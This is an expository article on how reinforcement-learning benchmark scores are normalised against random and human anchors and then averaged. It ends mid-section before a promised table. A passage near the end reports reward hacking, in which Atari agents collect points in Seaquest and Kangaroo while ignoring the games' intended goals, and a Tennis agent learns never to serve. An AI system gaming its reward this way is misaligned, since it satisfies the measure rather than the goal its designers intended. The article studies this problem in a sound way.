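# Human-normalised scores and optimality gaps in reinforcement-learning benchmarks

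## Why raw game scores have to be rescaled

Human-normalised scores and optimality gaps are two ways of reporting how well a computer program plays a collection of games. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Games suit this research because they already produce scores. But each game scores in its own units, so a program's scores on fifty games cannot sensibly be added up. The standard remedy is to rescale each score against two reference points, typically the scores of a random player and a human. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference points and on how the researcher then uses the rescaled scores, even though it looks like a simple percentage.

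### Agents, episodes and runs

The program that plays the game is the *agent*, and the game is its *environment*. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as moving the joystick left. The environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that can be zero or negative. One play of the game from start to end is an *episode*. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*, or raw score, which in a video game is usually the score shown on the screen.

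Raw game scores are an imperfect measure of good play, and rescaling does not fix this. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the goal.

Two trainings of the same agent on the same game, with the same settings, usually end with different scores because chance plays a large part in the outcome. Each independent training is called a *run*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) attributes the differences to randomness in the game, exploratory choices during learning, random starting values in the neural network, and even graphics processors that do not repeat a calculation identically. For a language model whose parameters stay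 fixed while it plays, a run is one independent trial. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of text games for language models, gives each model three trials per game and wipes its memory between them.

A benchmark's *task set* is the set of games on which it reports results. One common task set, Atari 100k, has 26 games and allows the agent two to three hours of play on each. Agarwal and colleagues score each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. With five runs per game, a typical number, 13,000 episodes are averaged into 130 run scores, which are then combined into one number in an abstract. Few researchers can do many more runs, because five on each of the fifty-odd games in the full Atari set take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time.

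### Levels and seeds

Some games are the same every time. In others, a program builds a new maze or a new set of enemies for each episode, and each instance is called a *level*. The program uses a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*. Seed 1 therefore always yields the same level, seed 2 yields another, and the number of possible levels is practically unlimited.

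Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games. The generator determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Li and colleagues do something similar with text games. Each of their 20 game templates produces many instances from different seeds, and they test all models on the same chosen instance.

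"Seed" can also refer to a training run. When Cobbe and colleagues report a mean "across 4 seeds", they mean that they trained the agent four times, not that they used four levels. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the word "runs", because fixing a training seed does not remove every source of randomness.

### Four hundred points in two games

Rescaling took hold with the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012; journal version 2013). It gives researchers a common interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It was meant to test general competence, so one learning method has to play many games without instructions specific to any of them. In the original version, each game always starts from the same state and has no randomness, so the difficulty comes from the variety of games.

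The games also differ in how they award points. The 2015 paper *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the average scores of a random player and a human reference player for each of 57 Atari games. The scores for a few games show how little their units have in common.

| Game | Random player | Human player | Human margin over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 28.8 |
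| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 6,899.9 |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | 12,761.2 |
| Atlantis | 12,850.0 | 29,028.1 | 16,178.1 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 |

A raw score of 400 is far above human level in Breakout but only slightly better than random play in Alien. In Breakout, it beats random play by 398.3 points, about 13.8 times the human player's margin of 28.8 over random play. In Alien, it beats random play by 172.2 points, about 0.025 times the human margin of 6,899.9.

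When raw scores are averaged, games with large scores dominate the result. An agent that goes from random play to human play gains 28.8 points in Breakout and 69,546.4 in Private Eye. In a raw average, the second improvement counts about 2,400 times as much as the first, only because Private Eye awards points on a larger scale.

The effect also appears when researchers compare two agents. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) took agents that learn a simulation of the game as they play. They trained new players entirely inside the finished simulation and measured how much worse these did in the real game. For an agent called TWISTER, the new player was 42,953 points worse in Up N Down and 98.5 points worse in Boxing. Divided by the human margin, the losses are about 3.8 and 8.2, so the Boxing loss is larger even though it looks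 trivial in points. Lu and colleagues used the same reference scores for these games that researchers used in 2015.

### One formula and three choices

All of these conversions use one formula. Write x for the raw score, L for the lower reference score and U for the upper one. The rescaled score is

z = (x − L) / (U − L).

The rescaled score z is 0 when the raw score equals L and 1 when it equals U. It varies linearly with the raw score, so it can be below 0 or above 1. The reference scores L and U are the *anchors*. When L is the score of random play and U is a human player's score, z is the human-normalised score.

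Dividing a raw score by the human score, without first subtracting the random-play score L from both, gives misleading percentages. In Atlantis, a random player scores 12,850 points, so an agent that had learned nothing would be rated at 44% of human performance. In Skiing, all the scores are negative. Dividing the random score of −17,098.1 by the human score of −4,336.9 puts random play at 394% of human performance, and an agent's percentage falls as it improves.

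Using both anchors makes the normalised score z independent of a game's scoring units and starting score. If a publisher had multiplied every Breakout score by ten, or started every player with a bonus of 1,000 points, the raw score x and the anchors L and U would all have changed together and z would have stayed the same. The formula does not make games equally hard, though, and a z of 0.5 may take far more skill in one game than in another.

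Other benchmarks keep the formula and change the anchors. Cobbe and colleagues choose two constants for each Procgen game that roughly bound the returns an agent can get, so z is nearly always between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set L to zero and U to the best score they could prove or find, which ranges from 7 to 6,300 across their games. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks from solved mathematical problems, and sets L to the score of a simple default strategy and U to the computed optimum.

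After setting the anchors, a researcher must decide whether to *cap* z, so that anything above 1 counts as exactly 1, and how to average many values of z into one. The agent with 400 points in both games shows how much these choices matter. Its average raw score is 400, against 3,579 for the human, which makes it look very weak. Its average z is about 6.9, nearly seven times the human margin, but with a cap at 1 the average is 0.51, about halfway to human level. Every metric in this field is some combination of anchors, cap and average, and a reader who knows all three can usually judge how much a headline figure means.

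### As well as a person, or as well as possible

The score z shows how the agent compares with a human player when U is that player's score, and how much room for improvement remains when U is the best attainable score. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because "superhuman" sounds as if no improvement is possible.

In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so returns run from −21 to 21. The human reference player averages 14.6, which is 1 on the human scale by definition, and a perfect 21 is only 1.18. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, the human is at about 0.85. An agent at 1.18 on the human scale therefore cannot score higher in Pong, but in Breakout 1.18 corresponds to a score of about 36, and the agents in the 2015 paper all passed 340.

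Nobody knows the best attainable score for most Atari games, but human world records give a lower bound. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the records for 58 games on the usual human-normalised scale, where the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the best-known Atari agents of the time, had a median of about 200%, which counts as "superhuman" relative to the reference player but is far below the human records.

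The second question is easier to answer where researchers can compute the optimum, though the answer still depends on what that optimum assumes. Shen and colleagues calculate theirs with full knowledge of the task, while the agent has to discover the hidden details. They note that an agent may be unable to reach a score of 1 however well it plays.

### Two phrases with two meanings

"Mean human score" can refer to an average over games or an average over people. The 2015 paper's best agent has a mean of 591.9% of human performance, which is an average over 57 games calculated from a single set of human reference scores. The "Human Mean" listed by Li and colleagues is an average over the players in their study, 21 to 30 people per game. That row shows 43.6 for the peak score, while the best player in each game averages 84.3, so it matters a good deal which humans an agent has beaten. It helps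 to call the average over games the *mean human-normalised score* and a reference averaged over a group of players the *mean-human reference*.

"Optimality gap" is worse, since both meanings describe a shortfall and both can appear in papers about the same kind of agent. Agarwal and colleagues use it for the amount by which normalised scores fall short of a threshold, normally 1, which on Atari means human level, not optimal play. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on haggling over prices, uses the term for the average payoff of a computed best strategy minus the agent's average payoff. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) also uses "optimality gap" in the second sense, as the heading for a comparison between learned strategies and the optimum found by checking every candidate schedule on small problems. The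 best learned strategies reach 92% to 93% of that optimum.

*Optimality gap* can mean either the shortfall below a threshold, such as the human score, or the distance from a perfect score. An agent that averages 14.6 in Pong matches the human, so its gap is zero in the first sense and 6.4 points in the second. The clearest usage is to keep *optimality gap* for the first and call the second the *distance from the optimum*.

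## The human-normalised score and the people behind it

The human-normalised score (HNS) is the rescaled score z with random play and a human player as its two anchors. For one agent in one game,

HNS = (agent − random) / (human − random).

Here *agent* is the agent's average return over a set of test episodes, *random* is the average return of a program that picks its actions at random, and *human* is the average return of the reference player in the same game. The denominator is the human margin. Researchers write the result as a fraction or a percentage, so 0.42 and 42% are the same score.

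An agent that does worse than random play has a negative normalised score. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), a comparison of agents that learn from little play, reports a mild case in which one version of the Rainbow agent scored −0.11% after 100,000 interactions with the game Kangaroo. Random and human play are about 3,000 points apart in Kangaroo, so the agent trailed the random player by about three points, which is probably luck. A large negative score usually means that the agent has learned a habit that loses points. For example, an agent that averages −22,000 points in Skiing, where random play averages −17,098.1, has a normalised score of −38%. Scores can also fall below −100%.

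### Variants of the formula

Some papers put absolute-value bars around the denominator:

HNS = (agent − random) / |human − random|.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) both use this form. The absolute-value bars change nothing when the person outscores the random player, as in all the usual Atari reference tables. They would matter in a game where random play outscores the person. If random play scores 10 points and the person scores 4, the plain formula gives −0.33 to an agent with 12 points, which beat both, and +0.5 to an agent with 7 points, which did worse than random play. With the bars, the first agent gets +0.33 and the second gets −0.5. But the person then gets −1, so a score of 1 no longer marks human level.

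A different variant compares two agents with each other. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures how far a new agent improves on an older baseline agent with

(new − baseline) / (max(baseline, human) − random).

If the person outscores the baseline, the variant is the difference between the two agents' human-normalised scores. If the baseline outscores the person, the denominator is the baseline's margin over random play. In Breakout, a baseline with 400 points and a new agent with 500 have human-normalised scores of about 13.8 and 17.3, a gain of roughly 350 percentage points. The variant gives 25%, because the extra 100 points are a quarter of the baseline's margin over random play. That seems the fairer description of the progress, and it keeps a weak human score from inflating the result.

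### One tester, two hours of practice

The human scores go back to 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. For comparison, they hired one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester's average return over those episodes became the human score for the game.

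Mnih and colleagues had the tester play on the same emulator (software that imitates the old console) as DQN, at the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second. They switched the sound off because DQN could not hear the game, and did not allow the tester to pause, save or reload. DQN played 30 test episodes per game, each also at most five minutes long. The random player chose a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button, and repeated it in between. Mnih and colleagues also tried a random player that chose 60 times a second, which changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% in only six games.

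DQN achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's margin over random play in 29 of 49 games, and "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" described it as comparable to the tester on that basis. "Human level" therefore meant three quarters of the margin that one person achieved after about two hours of practice on each game.

Later papers have given the same kind of reference inconsistent names. In *Atari-5* (2022), which proposes five games as a stand-in for the full Atari set, the column of human scores is headed "Av. Human". Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calls it the human average score baseline and takes a score above 100% to mean that an agent has passed average human performance. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* calls it a "beginner" baseline, while Emunds and colleagues describe their reference scores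 as coming from professional play. Most of these labels are partly right, since the tester was a professional at testing games but close to a beginner at each particular one. "Average human" is misleading because the average is taken over one person's episodes, not over many people.

Papers from 2026 still rely on such references, in which the human player had two hours to practise, although the agents have changed greatly in eleven years. Lu and colleagues used them to compare losses across games, as the previous section described. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test a new training rule on 40 Atari games, and states that its random and human scores follow Mnih and colleagues. Derstroff and colleagues use human references for 13 games.

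### Two tables under one citation

Two tables of human scores are in circulation, so anyone reproducing a human-normalised score has to find out which one was used. One covers the 49 games of the DQN paper. The other covers 57 games and appears, among other places, in the dueling-network paper from which the previous section took its examples. The human score for Alien is 6,875.4 in the 49-game table and 7,127.7 in the 57-game table. For Seaquest, the scores are 20,181.8 and 42,054.7. The random scores in the two tables agree apart from rounding.

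The citation alone does not establish which human scores a paper used. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which describes a faster implementation of DQN, credits Mnih and colleagues and lists a human score of 9.3 for Pong. Lu and colleagues also credit Mnih and colleagues but list 14.6. Other papers cite the dueling-network paper or the 2020 paper on Agent57, a later Atari agent.

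Here are DQN's own scores from 2015, normalised once with each table.

| Game | Random | Human (49-game table) | Human (57-game table) | DQN | HNS (49-game table) | HNS (57-game table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 6,875.4 | 7,127.7 | 3,069.3 | 43% | 41% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 1,496.4 | 742.0 | 3,358.6 | 246% | 604% |
| Beam Rider | 363.9 | 5,774.7 | 16,926.5 | 6,845.9 | 120% | 39% |
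| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 71.8 | 1,707% | 598% |
| Enduro | 0.0 | 309.6 | 860.5 | 301.8 | 97% | 35% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 5.5 | −38.7 | −0.8 | 94% | 172% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 18.9 | 132% | 112% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 42,054.7 | 5,286.0 | 26% | 12% |

The same DQN play can get very different human-normalised scores depending on the table. The choice hardly matters in Alien. In Beam Rider, however, DQN is superhuman with one table and at 39% with the other. In Fishing Derby, it is superhuman only with the table that puts it at 39% in Beam Rider. In Enduro, it is well above the 75% mark with the 49-game table and well below it with the 57-game table.

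The reason the tables differ is unclear. Several human scores, including those for Atlantis, Asterix, Frostbite and Freeway, are identical to the decimal in both, so the 57-game table cannot consist entirely of new measurements. Longer episodes could explain some of the increases, since a game of Pong may well last more than five minutes and a driver in Enduro passes more cars when given more time. But the human score for Assault is half as high in the 57-game table, and the score for Demon Attack drops from 3,401.3 to 1,971.0. Players cannot lose points in those games, so extra time cannot have lowered the scores. Different sessions or a different player seem more likely causes.

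The human scores for Pong and Boxing show which table a paper used: they are 9.3 and 4.3 in the 49-game table, and 14.6 and 12.1 in the 57-game table. Two papers' percentages are comparable only if both used the same table. Otherwise it is best to normalise the raw scores again using one table.

Some games are in neither table. For three of these, Zhang and colleagues, in the *ANO* paper, took reference scores from a 2020 paper by Vieillard and colleagues. The random and human scores are 0 and 3,000 for Elevator Action, 380 and 4,000 for Carnival, and 400 and 3,000 for Air Raid. Averages over real episodes are rarely so round, so these look like estimates. An agent that scores 1,500 points in Elevator Action gets 50% on this scale, but it should get 25% if a practised person would average 6,000. The three games are a small part of a 40-game set, but each counts as much in the average as a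 game with a measured human score.

### What a point is worth

The gap between the random and human scores in a game determines how much each point adds to an agent's human-normalised score. In the 57-game table, that gap is 12 points in Boxing and about 42,000 in Seaquest. One more point in Boxing therefore adds 8.3 percentage points to the normalised score, while the same gain in Seaquest takes about 3,500 points.

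This is a problem because the human margin often mostly reflects how the tester happened to do, not how hard the game is. A Boxing match ends when one side has landed 100 points' worth of punches, so the best possible return is 100. That return gives a human-normalised score of about 830% with the 57-game table and 2,380% with the 49-game table. A perfect return in Pong gives 118% and 139%. An agent that plays both games perfectly therefore looks several times better at Boxing, entirely because the human player was close to the ceiling in Pong and barely above chance in Boxing.

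One agent's human-normalised scores can differ greatly between games because the human tester beat random play by far more points in some games than in others. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* reports that OTRainbow, a version of Rainbow, scored 202.5% in Boxing after 500,000 interactions and 0.11% in Private Eye. The Private Eye score was still about 75 points above random play, more than the tester's whole margin in Boxing, but the percentage is tiny because the tester scored almost 70,000 points there.

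When the tester beats the random player by only a small margin, the tester's luck also has a larger effect on the normalised score. If the tester had averaged 5.3 points in Boxing instead of 4.3, which could easily happen over 20 episodes, DQN's score would have dropped from 1,707% to about 1,380%. One more point in Seaquest would have had no visible effect. Double Dunk, a basketball game in which the return is the difference between the two sides' points, is even more sensitive than Boxing. The tester beats the random player by 3.1 points in the 49-game table and by about 2.2 in the 57-game table, so one extra basket per game adds 65 to 93 percentage points to an agent's score.

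So a score of 500% means that the agent beat random play by five times as many points as the person did, not that it is five times as good as a person. The next section covers how such scores affect an average over many games.

### Beginner, professional or record holder

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde proposed a much stronger human in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*. They kept the formula and put the human world record in place of the tester:

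record-normalised score = (agent − random) / (record − random).

The records come from Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video-game high scores. It had records for 58 of the 61 games tested, all except Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis.

On this scale, Rainbow's published results have a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. Its median of about 200% on the usual scale is also correct. In the median game, Rainbow scored about twice as far above chance as the tester did, and covered about a twenty-fifth of the distance from chance to the highest recorded human score.

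Toromanoff and colleagues then retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. These include *sticky actions*, where the emulator occasionally repeats the agent's previous action so that the agent cannot succeed by memorising a fixed sequence. The agent also gets no signal when it loses a life, and must choose among all 18 joystick actions in every game. The median fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, a drop almost as large as the difference they found between DQN and Rainbow when they trained both in the same way. The usual reference scores therefore depend on training conditions, which a single percentage does not show.

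They also sorted games into classes by record-normalised score: below 1% is "failing", below 10% "poor", below 50% "medium", below 100% "fair", and anything above that "superhuman". These labels are easier to defend than ones based on the tester's score, but the record is also an awkward reference point. It is the most dedicated player's single best attempt, while the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. Some records took several hours of continuous play, so in games that a good player can keep going indefinitely, they reflect stamina as much as skill. Records also change, so a record-normalised score needs a date for others to check it.

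By 2021 the best agents had caught up with the records on one measure, the mean record-normalised score. Fan extended the list of records to all 57 standard games and calculated a mean of 125.92% for Agent57 and 154.27% for a newer agent, GDI-H3. A few very high scores can raise a mean substantially, so these figures do not imply that either agent held most of the records. Agent57 had also beaten the usual human reference in all 57 games, so its developers claimed that it outperformed the human benchmark. Fan does not accept the label "superhuman" for Agent57, partly because of the records and partly because of how much practice it needed.

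The reference score need not come from a human. Simulated robot tasks have no natural human score, so Zhang and colleagues in the *ANO* paper use an *expert-normalised score*, which has the same formula as the human-normalised score but takes TD3, a learning algorithm from 2018, as the "expert". Their method has a median of 1.01 on this scale, which means it does about as well as TD3 in a typical task. Because an "expert" can be a person or an algorithm, it helps to check which one a table of scores uses.

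The tester's score is a sensible reference for judging whether an agent has learned to play a game competently at all, but the human record is the right one for judging whether any human could do better.

### What a fair human baseline needs

Scores from a single tester don't show how much people differ, so a researcher can't tell whether the next tester would have scored twice as much. Testing more players solves this, as in the text games of Li and colleagues and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The researcher can then report the spread of scores and whether an agent beats the typical player, the best one or nearly everybody. Twenty episodes from one person estimate that person's average quite well but don't show how other people would score.

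The comparison with the tester is most lopsided in the amount of practice, since the tester had only two hours. Fan converts the training data of Atari agents into playing time. The common budget of 200 million frames is 38.5 days of nonstop play, and the 100 billion frames that Agent57 used are 52.7 years, longer than Atari games had existed. The Atari 100k task set gives an agent about as much play as the tester had. In the 2020 comparison of data-efficient agents, the versions of Rainbow trained on that amount of play had medians of 2% and 20% of the human margin, against about 200% for the original Rainbow after 200 million frames.

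Agents now learn much faster. Lu and colleagues reproduced the Simulus agent, which averaged 20.8 in Pong under the Atari 100k budget of about two hours of play. The human reference score is 14.6 even in the table that gives the higher figure. Exceeding human performance after two hours of play is a stronger claim than exceeding it after 38 days, so a normalised score means little without the training budget.

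Episode length can matter even more. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows in proportion to the time allowed. Recent papers had commonly allowed 30 minutes per episode, while Machado and colleagues had recommended five, so the same agent could score six times as high with the longer limit.

Time limits can just as easily differ between the agent and the human tester. Zhang and colleagues stop Atlantis after 27,000 steps, which at four frames per step is 30 minutes. The tester's score of 29,028.1 came from episodes of at most five minutes. If the tester used all five minutes, an agent that scored points at the same rate for half an hour would reach about 174,000 points and a human-normalised score of about 10, without playing any better than the tester.

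Toromanoff and colleagues therefore recommend no time limit, except that an episode should end if the player goes five minutes without any reward. This gives an agent the same freedom as the people who set the records. With a limit of five minutes per episode, Rainbow's median record-normalised score was 2.35% and it beat no records. With 30 minutes, the median was 2.61% and Rainbow beat one record. Without a limit, the median was 2.83% and Rainbow beat three records.

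Agents and people should also see the same thing and have the same controls. The tester looked at the screen, whereas the agents of Derstroff and colleagues receive the types, positions and speeds of the game's objects, which a program reads from the console's memory. When the researchers expressed positions relative to the player's character instead of the screen, one agent's average score over 13 games rose from 0.54 to 1.10, which they describe as approximately human level. This is a good result for the method, since the agent had the same information before and after the change. The comparison with a person is weaker, because the person had to find the objects first and the agent had practised for 40 million frames, or more than seven days of play.

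The comparison can also be biased against the agent. Sticky actions make games harder for the agent, and the 2015 human tester played without them.

Incentives are the hardest part of a human baseline to reconstruct afterwards. A tester who is paid the same whatever the score has less reason than a record hunter to concentrate through the twentieth episode. This probably matters most in slow games, where a lapse after four minutes can lose many points. A researcher measuring a new baseline can address this by paying players partly by score and reporting that. For a baseline from 2015, the best anyone can do is remember that the figure is what one person scored on the day, which may be well below what that person could have scored.

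### How the agent earned its points

The human-normalised score depends only on an agent's total game score, so even a perfect human baseline would not capture how the agent plays. Toromanoff and colleagues note that an agent exploring Tennis at random loses far more points than it wins, and so learns to do nothing, for example by never serving. An agent that never serves scores 0. In the 49-game table the random player averages −23.8 and the human tester −8.9, so a score of 0 normalises to about 160%, which is usually read as superhuman.

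Emunds and colleagues tried to measure play more directly in two games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, by counting progress towards the goals in each game's manual. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine to rescue divers and bring them to the surface, so the researchers counted the divers. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top platform to free her baby, so they counted the platforms she reached. Both games also award points for other things, and agents tend to pursue those points instead. In Seaquest they only shoot enemies, and in Kangaroo they stay low down and box monkeys or catch falling apples. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the agent collects the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

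Their own system, NEXUS, splits a game into skills, which in Seaquest are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. A language model reads the manual and writes a reward for each skill, and a neural network learns each skill. A layer above chooses which skill to use at any moment. In its simplest form this layer is a short list of rules: surface if the oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, otherwise fight if an enemy is close, otherwise go for a diver.

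The researchers compared NEXUS with standard agents trained on the same 200 million frames, with six runs each. NEXUS usually matched or beat them on the game's own score, and it did clearly better on divers and platforms. The researchers also removed all enemies from Seaquest after training, which should make the game easier. The standard agents still did poorly on the manual's goal, while the versions of NEXUS with readable rules improved.

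This is good evidence that two agents with similar returns can play quite differently, and that an HNS does not capture the difference. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since Emunds and colleagues picked Seaquest and Kangaroo partly because agents were known to exploit them. NEXUS also had an advantage on the manual's goals, because its skill rewards came from the same manual, while the standard agents had only the score. The results suggest that agents do what they are rewarded for, and that the score in these two games rewards the wrong behaviour.

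Counting goals does not replace normalisation either. Mnih and colleagues recorded the tester's points, but nobody knows how many divers the tester rescued or how often the tester reached the top platform, so these goals have no human anchor. The tester may well have spent most of Seaquest shooting sharks too. Without anchors, a researcher again has no way to average a count of divers in one game with a count of platforms in another.

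## Averaging human-normalised scores over many games

An agent that plays 26 games has 26 human-normalised scores, each usually based on several runs. To compare agents by a single number, researchers mostly use the mean, the median or the interquartile mean (IQM) of these scores, and the choice often determines which agent ranks higher.

### Three averages and one example

Suppose researchers train an agent N times on each of M games. Each run gives one human-normalised score, and g(m) is the average of the N scores in game m. The *mean* is the average of the game averages:

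mean = (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(M)) / M.

The *median* is the middle value when the M game averages are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle values if M is even. To compute the *IQM*, researchers pool all M × N run scores, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. On Atari 100k with five runs per game, the IQM is the average of roughly the middle 65 of 130 run scores, while the median depends only on the 13th and 14th of the 26 game averages.

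Here are two invented agents with one run in each of four games.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Agent A leads on all three averages. The median and the IQM are equal here because the middle half of four scores is the two middle scores. Yet B is near or above human level in every game, while A gets only a fifth of the human margin in game 1.

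A's lead on the mean comes entirely from game 4. Without that game, A averages 0.83 and B 0.93. A's lead on the median and the IQM comes from game 3, and it would be the same if A had scored 1.6 instead of 7.5 in game 4, or zero in game 1.

Real results are often as lopsided as A's. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports three runs of several agents on each of 56 Atari games. DQN looks twice as good as PPO, another standard learning algorithm, by mean score (9.49 and 4.47), but their IQMs are almost equal (1.89 and 1.90). Agarwal and colleagues found two agents with scores above 50 in the game James Bond. On their set of 55 games, a score of 50 in one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level.

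The median has the opposite problem, because an agent could score zero in 12 of the 26 Atari 100k games without lowering it. The IQM is a compromise that drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

### The performance profile

A *performance profile* is a curve that keeps more of the information. For each score level τ, it shows the fraction of all M × N runs that score above τ:

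profile(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (M × N).

At τ = 0.5, the profile is 75% for agent A and 100% for agent B. At τ = 1.1 it is 50% for A and 25% for B, and at τ = 2 it is 25% for A and zero for B. B is therefore ahead at low score levels and A at high ones. If one agent's curve were never below the other's, and above it somewhere, that agent would *stochastically dominate* the other. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is rare on benchmarks with many games.

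When no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean. A's profile has a long tail that stays at 25% from a score of 1.5 to 7.5, which contributes 1.5 of A's mean of 2.5. Agarwal and Castro (2021) point out in *RLiable*, an introduction to a software library for these statistics, that the IQM is also an area in the same diagram. The optimality gap, the shortfall below human level that the next section covers, is another.

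A profile can show why two averages disagree. After 200 million frames, the agent IQN has more runs than Rainbow above every score level from 2 upwards, but fewer above lower levels. Which agent is better depends on whether a reader cares more about reaching twice the human margin or having fewer poor games.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest comparing two agents by their *probability of improvement*, the chance that a random run of one beats a random run of the other in the same game, averaged over games. For A and B it is 50%, since each wins two games. The size of the win doesn't matter, so an agent that is 1% better in every game gets the same figure as one that is twice as good in every game.

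### A hundred runs of Atari 100k

All of these averages depend on chance differences between runs. In *GREMLIN* (2026), which tests a training rule that a program learned from randomly generated games, three of five runs on Space Invaders scored 271 to 284 points and the other two scored 19 and 34, so the average of about 177 is far from every run's score.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such luck affects published comparisons. They trained five Atari 100k agents descended from Rainbow (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on all 26 games, whereas most papers on the benchmark used three or five runs. They then simulated small studies by drawing a few of the 100 runs at random, calculating the median and repeating this 100,000 times.

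The medians from small samples varied so much that a paper could easily rank two agents in the wrong order. The larger experiment suggests that DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures suggested the opposite. According to Agarwal and Castro, the published medians were typically too high for CURL, SPR and DrQ and too low for DER.

Small samples also bias the median, so its errors do not cancel out over many small studies. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 in one game and 0.6 in another, and scores 0 or 1 with equal chance in a third. The true averages are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. But with one run per game, the median is 0.2 when the third score is 0 and 0.6 when it is 1, so it averages 0.4 over many such studies.

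In the Atari data, the expected median for SPR changed by 0.03 between studies with five runs and studies with 100 runs. That is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 improvement over a version of DrQ. Between three runs and 100 runs, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05, while its expected IQM changed by only 0.006.

To find out how many runs a fair comparison needs, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, reliably detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. They concluded that the median needs about 50 to 100 runs on Atari 100k, which few research groups have the compute to do. The IQM detected the same improvements with far fewer runs.

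### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range with every average, and estimating the range by *stratified bootstrap*. The researcher takes the N scores of each game and draws N scores from them at random, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The method is called "stratified" because the researcher draws separately for each game. The researcher then calculates the mean, median or IQM of the new set, and repeats the whole process many times, typically 50,000. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

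The method works better for a whole benchmark than for one game. Three runs of a single game allow only ten different resamples, but three runs of each of 26 games give 78 scores, which can be combined in a vast number of ways. Agarwal and colleagues checked how often the intervals contained the value calculated from 200 runs of DER. Ten runs per game were enough to give good intervals for the median and the IQM, while intervals from three runs were too narrow. Intervals for a single game's mean needed at least 20 to 30 runs.

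With five runs per game, the interval for the improvement in median was 0.01 to 0.21 from DER to the version of DrQ tested, and −0.09 to 0.18 from DrQ to SPR. The second interval includes zero, but SPR may still be better than DrQ. The interval for SPR's improvement over DER also included zero with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that the improvement was real.

These intervals show only how the result might change with new runs on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random, the intervals became much wider, because scores vary more between games than between runs.

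### The best agent on average and the worst on half the games

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for real agents that resemble A in the example. They studied agents that learn a simulation of the game and practise inside it, which had recently passed a mean of 1 on Atari 100k. They averaged the scores of four such agents (IRIS, TWM, DreamerV3 and STORM) in each of the 26 games. They called the 13 games where that average was at least 0.75 "agent-optimal" and the other 13 "human-optimal".

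They then compared six agents, including their own agent, JEDI, and DIAMOND, whose simulation produces pictures with the same technique as many image generators. The last column is calculated from the mean scores on the two halves.

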